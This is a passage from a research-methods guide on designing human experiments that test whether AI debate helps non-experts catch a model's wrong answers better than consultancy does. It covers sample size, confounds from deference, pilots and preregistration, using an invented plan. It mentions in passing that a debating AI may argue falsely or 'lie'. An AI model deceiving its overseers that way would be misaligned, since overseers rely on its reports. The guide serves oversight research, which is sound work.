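When using one method doesn't affect how judges use the next, researchers can balance both judges and questions across methods. They divide the questions into two sets, A and B. Half the judges, chosen at random, use debate for set A and consultancy for set B, and the other half do the reverse. Half of each group starts with debate. Every judge then uses both methods, every question appears under both, and nobody sees a question twice. If the first method changes how judges use the second, for instance by teaching them how an AI lies, a separate group of judges for each method is safer, though it requires more judges.

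### When a small pool is enough

A small group can be enough when researchers want to learn how people use a system rather than estimate how often something happens. For example, a qualitative study might follow eight tutors for three months as they work with an AI assistant. Repeated interviews could reveal when the tutors stop checking its suggestions, what makes them suspicious and how their habits change, none of which a single session with hundreds of people would show.

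If a problem affects a quarter of all tutors, a group of eight chosen at random has a 90% chance of including at least one person who has it. For a problem that affects one tutor in 20, the chance is only 34%. Eight tutors are also too few for a useful estimate of how common a problem is. If two of them have it, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of all tutors affected runs from 3% to 65%.

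## How would a reviewer find and repair these flaws in an actual plan?

This section uses an invented plan in which a researcher wants to show that debate helps people supervise AI. Twenty graduate students will each judge ten two-choice general-knowledge questions, drawn at random from an online quiz. They answer the first five alone. On the other five, a model states and defends its own answer, while a second copy of the model argues for the alternative. Everyone receives the same flat payment. The researcher knows from earlier tests that similar students are right 80% of the time without help, the model is right 90% of the time, and the ceiling is 95%. The stated hypothesis is that debate improves accuracy.

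### What the first draft could show

The study would produce 100 judgments with debate and 100 without. Even if all of them were independent, the study would need a difference of at least 13 or 14 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Since 15 points separate unaided students from the ceiling, debate would have to recover about nine-tenths of that gap. In the New York University study, human debates recovered 80% of the gap. Recovering 80% here would add 12 points, which this study would detect about 70% of the time. A method that recovered 40% would add six points, and this study would miss that difference four times out of five.

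The study could also report a success that had nothing to do with debate. A student who always accepted the model's answer would be right 90% of the time. If the students judged 90 of 100 debates correctly and answered 80 of 100 questions correctly on their own, the usual test would give p = 0.048. Students who answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest would score close to 100%, giving the researcher about a 90% chance of a significant result without anyone having assessed an argument.

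The model would be wrong in only about ten of the 100 debates. If students rejected five of those ten wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from 19% to 81%.

A reviewer should repair the sample size last. Recruiting 200 students instead of 20 would help researchers detect a real gain, but it would also make them more likely to mistake deference for a gain.

### Repairs in order of consequence

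Later decisions in this table depend on earlier ones. For example, the task and the comparison determine the expected accuracy, which the researcher needs to calculate a sample size.

| Decision | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Debate improves accuracy | Non-lawyers reject more of a model's wrong answers with debate than with open consultancy |
| Task | General-knowledge quiz | 96 contract-law questions, half of which the model gets wrong |
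| Comparison | No help | Open consultancy |
| Judges | 20 students, who use debate second | 120 people without legal training, assigned at random to one method |
| Leaks | Answers are easy to look up | Reworded questions, frozen transcripts, balanced answer positions |
| Pay | Flat fee | Hourly rate plus $5 per correct answer |
| Sample | 100 judgments per condition | 60 judges per condition, eight questions each |

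The researcher should write down the claim and the result that would refute it at the same time. In the revision, the claim fails if the 95% interval for the increase in the share of wrong answers that people reject lies entirely below 15 percentage points. If the model is right 75% of the time in ordinary use, a 15-point increase would mean people accept about four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Another researcher might reasonably choose a different threshold, but should choose it before seeing the data.

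Suppose that on the new task, people without legal training are right 55% of the time alone, the model is right on 75% of a larger set of questions, and the ceiling is 92%. The researcher keeps all the questions the model got wrong and an equal number that it got right. Judges in both groups see the model's answer and its argument, so deferring to the model would give both groups the same score and could no longer look like a benefit of debate. Every judge also answers alone before seeing any AI output, so the study can measure unaided accuracy without a third group.

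To screen for legal training, the researcher should ask people about their work and study before admitting them. Recchia and colleagues collected this information in their second experiment and used it in their analysis. The experiment's questions covered surgery and two areas of law, yet of the 116 participants, including the ten without AI help, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and ten in law. The researcher should also recruit more people than the study needs. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after exclusions. At the same rate, the revised study would have to recruit about 163 people to keep 120.

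Including more of the model's mistakes also gives judges a stronger incentive to check its answers. A judge who copies the model now gets four of eight questions (50%) right, and one who reaches 65% accuracy by checking earns about $6 more. With the natural mix of answers, copying would give 75% accuracy, and reaching 80% by checking would earn only $2 more.

### Are 60 judges per method enough?

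Sixty judges answering eight questions each make 480 judgments per method. If two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 480 judgments are equivalent to about 356 independent ones. With accuracy near 75%, the study could detect a difference of about nine percentage points between methods.

Being able to detect a nine-point difference would be enough for a comparison with unaided judges, who are 37 points below the ceiling, but not for a comparison of overall accuracy with open consultancy. If open consultancy scores 75%, it is only 17 points below the ceiling, and a method that closed 40% of that gap would add about seven points. Detecting a seven-point difference would take about 91 judges per method, and detecting a five-point difference would take about 184.

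When the model is usually right, overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well judges catch its errors. If the model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, the share of its mistakes that judges reject would have to rise by 36 percentage points to raise overall accuracy by nine points. The revised claim therefore concerns only wrong answers. The next table assumes that each method has 60 judges and that judges using open consultancy reject 30% of the model's wrong answers.

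| Outcome | Judgments per method | Smallest difference the study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, model wrong on a quarter | 480 | 9 points |
| Wrong answers rejected, model wrong on a quarter | 120 | 18 points |
| Wrong answers rejected, model wrong on half | 240 | 13 points |

With half the answers wrong, 60 judges per method are therefore enough to test the revised claim, though with little margin. The 13-point figure applies only to these questions. If the benefit of debate varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need a difference of about 15 points to support a conclusion about new questions of the same kind.

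The sample is too small to show that debate improves decisions overall. When the model is right 75% of the time, rejecting an extra 13% of its wrong answers improves overall accuracy only if judges reject less than an extra 4.3% of its right answers. A study this size could fail to detect a rise of almost ten percentage points in the share of right answers that judges reject. The researcher should report the rejection rates for both right and wrong answers and not claim a net benefit.

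A reviewer should ask for these targets in percentage points, because standard labels for effect sizes can mislead. Carro and colleagues chose their minimum sample to detect a "medium" effect, defined as 0.25 on a scale called Cohen's f. In a simple comparison of two groups with accuracy near 50%, that is a difference of 25 points. Recchia and colleagues planned their first experiment to detect a "small" effect on a different scale, which turned out to be about four points.

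### When one repair undoes another

Harder questions take expert time to check. To collect 48 mistakes from a model that is right 75% of the time, the researcher needs about 192 questions. If two lawyers spend 20 minutes on each, that is 128 hours. A model that is right 95% of the time would require 960 questions and 640 hours. Questions with a published answer key reduce this work, because the researcher can use the key to find apparent mistakes and ask the lawyers to check only the 96 questions that enter the study. But participants may find published questions online, so the researcher has to reword them before the lawyers check them, then run the model again in case the new wording changes its answer.

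They also lengthen sessions. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants typically spent 18 minutes on the tutorial and seven on each question. At ten minutes a question, the revised study would take more than an hour and a half. Splitting it into two sessions would reduce fatigue, but some judges would not return for the second. Halving the number of questions per judge would avoid both problems but require almost twice as many judges.

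Skilled judges are scarce, and training 120 people for five hours each would take 600 hours, while training 20 would take 100. If each of those 20 then judged 24 questions with each method, they would produce as many judgments as the 120 untrained people, in the same total judging time. Their judgments of wrong answers would be as informative as about 190 independent ones per method, compared with about 210 for the larger group, assuming that about half of the variation in skill carries over between methods. The researcher would lose little precision but would learn only about trained judges. Practice with one method might also affect how the judges used the other.

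The conflict over realism is harder to resolve. People will probably trust a model less if half its answers are wrong. But if the researcher kept the natural mix, with the model right 95% of the time, 60 judges would see only 24 wrong answers between them. Matching the 240 in the revised plan would take about 600 judges per method. The artificial mix is the better choice for testing whether people can catch mistakes, with a small extra group seeing the natural mix to show how much the mix changes behaviour. If the claim is about how often people will catch mistakes at work, the study needs the natural mix and a budget for the extra judges.

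### What to learn from a pilot

Michael and colleagues began their pilots in autumn 2022 by taking part themselves, then held full trials with members of the university's debate team. They tried several length limits and found that debaters did not always use the longer ones but struggled to make a complete argument within the shorter ones. The pilots also led them to add judge participation. The researchers took nearly a year from the start of the pilots to finalise the results, and they attribute this to the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics.

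These pilots improved the debates, but the researchers still added consultancy late, and judges still tended to stop too early. A trial run of every condition, with judges who had no stake in the project, might have exposed both problems. Researchers who test their own study can find confusing instructions and broken software, but they are likely to be more patient than the people they later recruit.

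The revised plan needs a pilot in two stages. In the first, which has no debates, the lawyers answer the questions independently, and the researcher tests whether search engines and chatbots reveal the answers. In the second, 24 people from the intended source complete the whole procedure, half with each method. The thresholds below are suggestions for this plan, not an accepted standard. If a result falls between the two columns, the researcher needs more pilot data.

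| Measurement | Continue | Stop and redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which both lawyers choose the same answer | 90% or more | Below 80% |
| Unaided accuracy | 65% or less | 75% or more |
| Accuracy after reading a lawyer's account of both sides | 80% or more | 65% or less |
| Wrong answers rejected with open consultancy | 50% or less | 70% or more |
| Correct answers predicted from surface features alone | 60% or less | 70% or more |
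| People who start but do not finish | 15% or less | 30% or more |

The limit on unaided accuracy follows from the two-option format. Judges who are right 65% of the time without help probably know about 30% of the answers and guess the rest, so they could reject about 30% of the model's mistakes from memory. If they were right 75% of the time, they could reject half.

A pilot this small can't estimate the benefit of debate. With 12 people per method, the difference between methods in the percentage of wrong answers rejected would have a margin of error of about 20 points. If the researcher abandoned the project because debate looked unhelpful in the pilot, or chose the sample size from a large pilot difference, the decision would be based on chance variation.

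In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues used a 20-person pilot to test recruitment. They initially recruited only British Prolific users who had already taken a logical-reasoning test and had no professional experience in medicine or law. So many people dropped out after the initial test that the researchers opened the main study to any British user with a good approval rating and a suitable computer, and moved the reasoning tests to the end. Their preregistration had described this wider pool as a fallback in case too few people signed up. The change solved the shortage but removed the requirement that participants have no experience in the fields the questions covered.

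### Running the analysis on invented data

Before collecting data, the researcher can write the analysis program and run it on simulated results. Each simulated judge gets a true rate of rejecting wrong answers, drawn from a distribution around the 30% average. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about ten percentage points between judges. Each question gets its own difficulty and benefit from debate. The program generates the verdicts, runs the planned test and records whether the result is significant. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times for each of several assumptions about how judges behave.

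About 50 of the 1,000 simulated studies should be significant by chance if debate has no effect, and about 800 should be significant if it increases the rejection of wrong answers by 15 points on average. A third simulation, in which every judge defers whenever they don't know the answer, is particularly useful for a reviewer because the revised plan should again produce about 50 significant results, while the first draft would produce about 900.

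A power simulation depends on assumptions, including how much people's scores will vary. The power target that Recchia and colleagues simulated for their second experiment implies that they expected a standard deviation of about 13 points, but it was four and six points in the two main groups. It was 12 among the ten people who worked without AI, so seeing the same AI answers may have made people's scores more alike. If they had underestimated the variation instead, the study would have been too small. A pilot with the real materials can roughly check this assumption.

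### What preregistration fixes in place

A preregistration is a dated public record of the plan. For the revised study, it should contain the claim, the result that would refute it, the main outcome, the exclusion rules, the sample size, the analysis program and a simpler analysis to use if the planned one fails. It should also say that pilot participants will not count towards the final sample.

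Recchia and colleagues published corrections to their registered plan. Their statistical models for the first experiment included the method as a fixed effect and also grouped participants by method in the random effects, so the models would have accounted for differences between the methods twice. They removed the grouping, and no result changed meaningfully. Fitting the models to simulated data before registration would probably have revealed the problem.

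The corrections to the second experiment concerned its design. The researchers had not registered the change in payment between the two waves or the group of ten people without AI. The published list shows that the comparison between people with and without research guidance was planned and the comparison with the ten people was exploratory.

Reviewers should see the plan before the researcher registers it, while it is still easy to change. Registering the first draft in full would not have fixed its main comparison, which mixed the effect of debate with the effect of deference.

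### Objections the author can check

A reviewer will usually get further by predicting a result that the author could check in a day or two than by offering an opinion. If the reviewer writes only that "the questions are too easy," the author can answer by adding a sentence to the limitations. For the first draft, a reviewer might make the following predictions.

| Objection | Predicted result |
|---|---|
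| The questions are too easy | Twenty new people who answer alone will average more than 75% |
| Judges can succeed by deferring | If the model's answer replaces every debate verdict, about half of simulated studies will still show a significant gain |
| The study is too small | If debate truly adds six points, about 800 of 1,000 simulated studies will miss it |
| Participants can look up the answers | A search for the exact wording will answer at least 15 of 20 questions |
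| Too few of the model's answers are wrong | A random draw of 100 questions will contain fewer than 20 model errors |

The author can check the second and third predictions without recruiting anyone. The reviewer should also say what result would settle each objection. If the 20 new people average 60%, for example, the first objection is probably wrong and the reviewer should withdraw it. A prediction also shows how much an objection matters. A reviewer who suspects that speaking order influences judges, but expects it to change the result by only one point, should not delay the study for that reason.

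Some objections can't be checked quickly. For example, nobody can establish in a pilot whether results from contract law will apply to future AI systems. The author can address such objections by narrowing the claim.

### When a flawed small study is worth running

The first draft would make a reasonable pilot. In an afternoon, the researcher would learn whether students understood the instructions, how long they took and what they did when the two copies of the model disagreed. The main comparison would still be uninterpretable, so the researcher should not publish the results as a test of debate.

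A small study can also be enough when a question takes only a few cases to answer. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for example, two of the ten people without AI scored high, which showed that the task was possible.

Some flaws make a positive result more convincing. If debate produces a large gain over open consultancy even though the judges are untrained and the honest debater argues badly, better conditions would probably not remove the gain. A null result from the same study would be only weak evidence that debate doesn't help. This reasoning applies only when the reviewer is confident about the direction of the bias. It did not apply to the first draft, because that draft's flaws could either hide a benefit or create one.

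Before running a small study, the researcher can write down what they would do next after a positive, a negative and an unclear result. If the next step is the same in all three cases, the participants' time would be better spent on a pilot of the revised plan.
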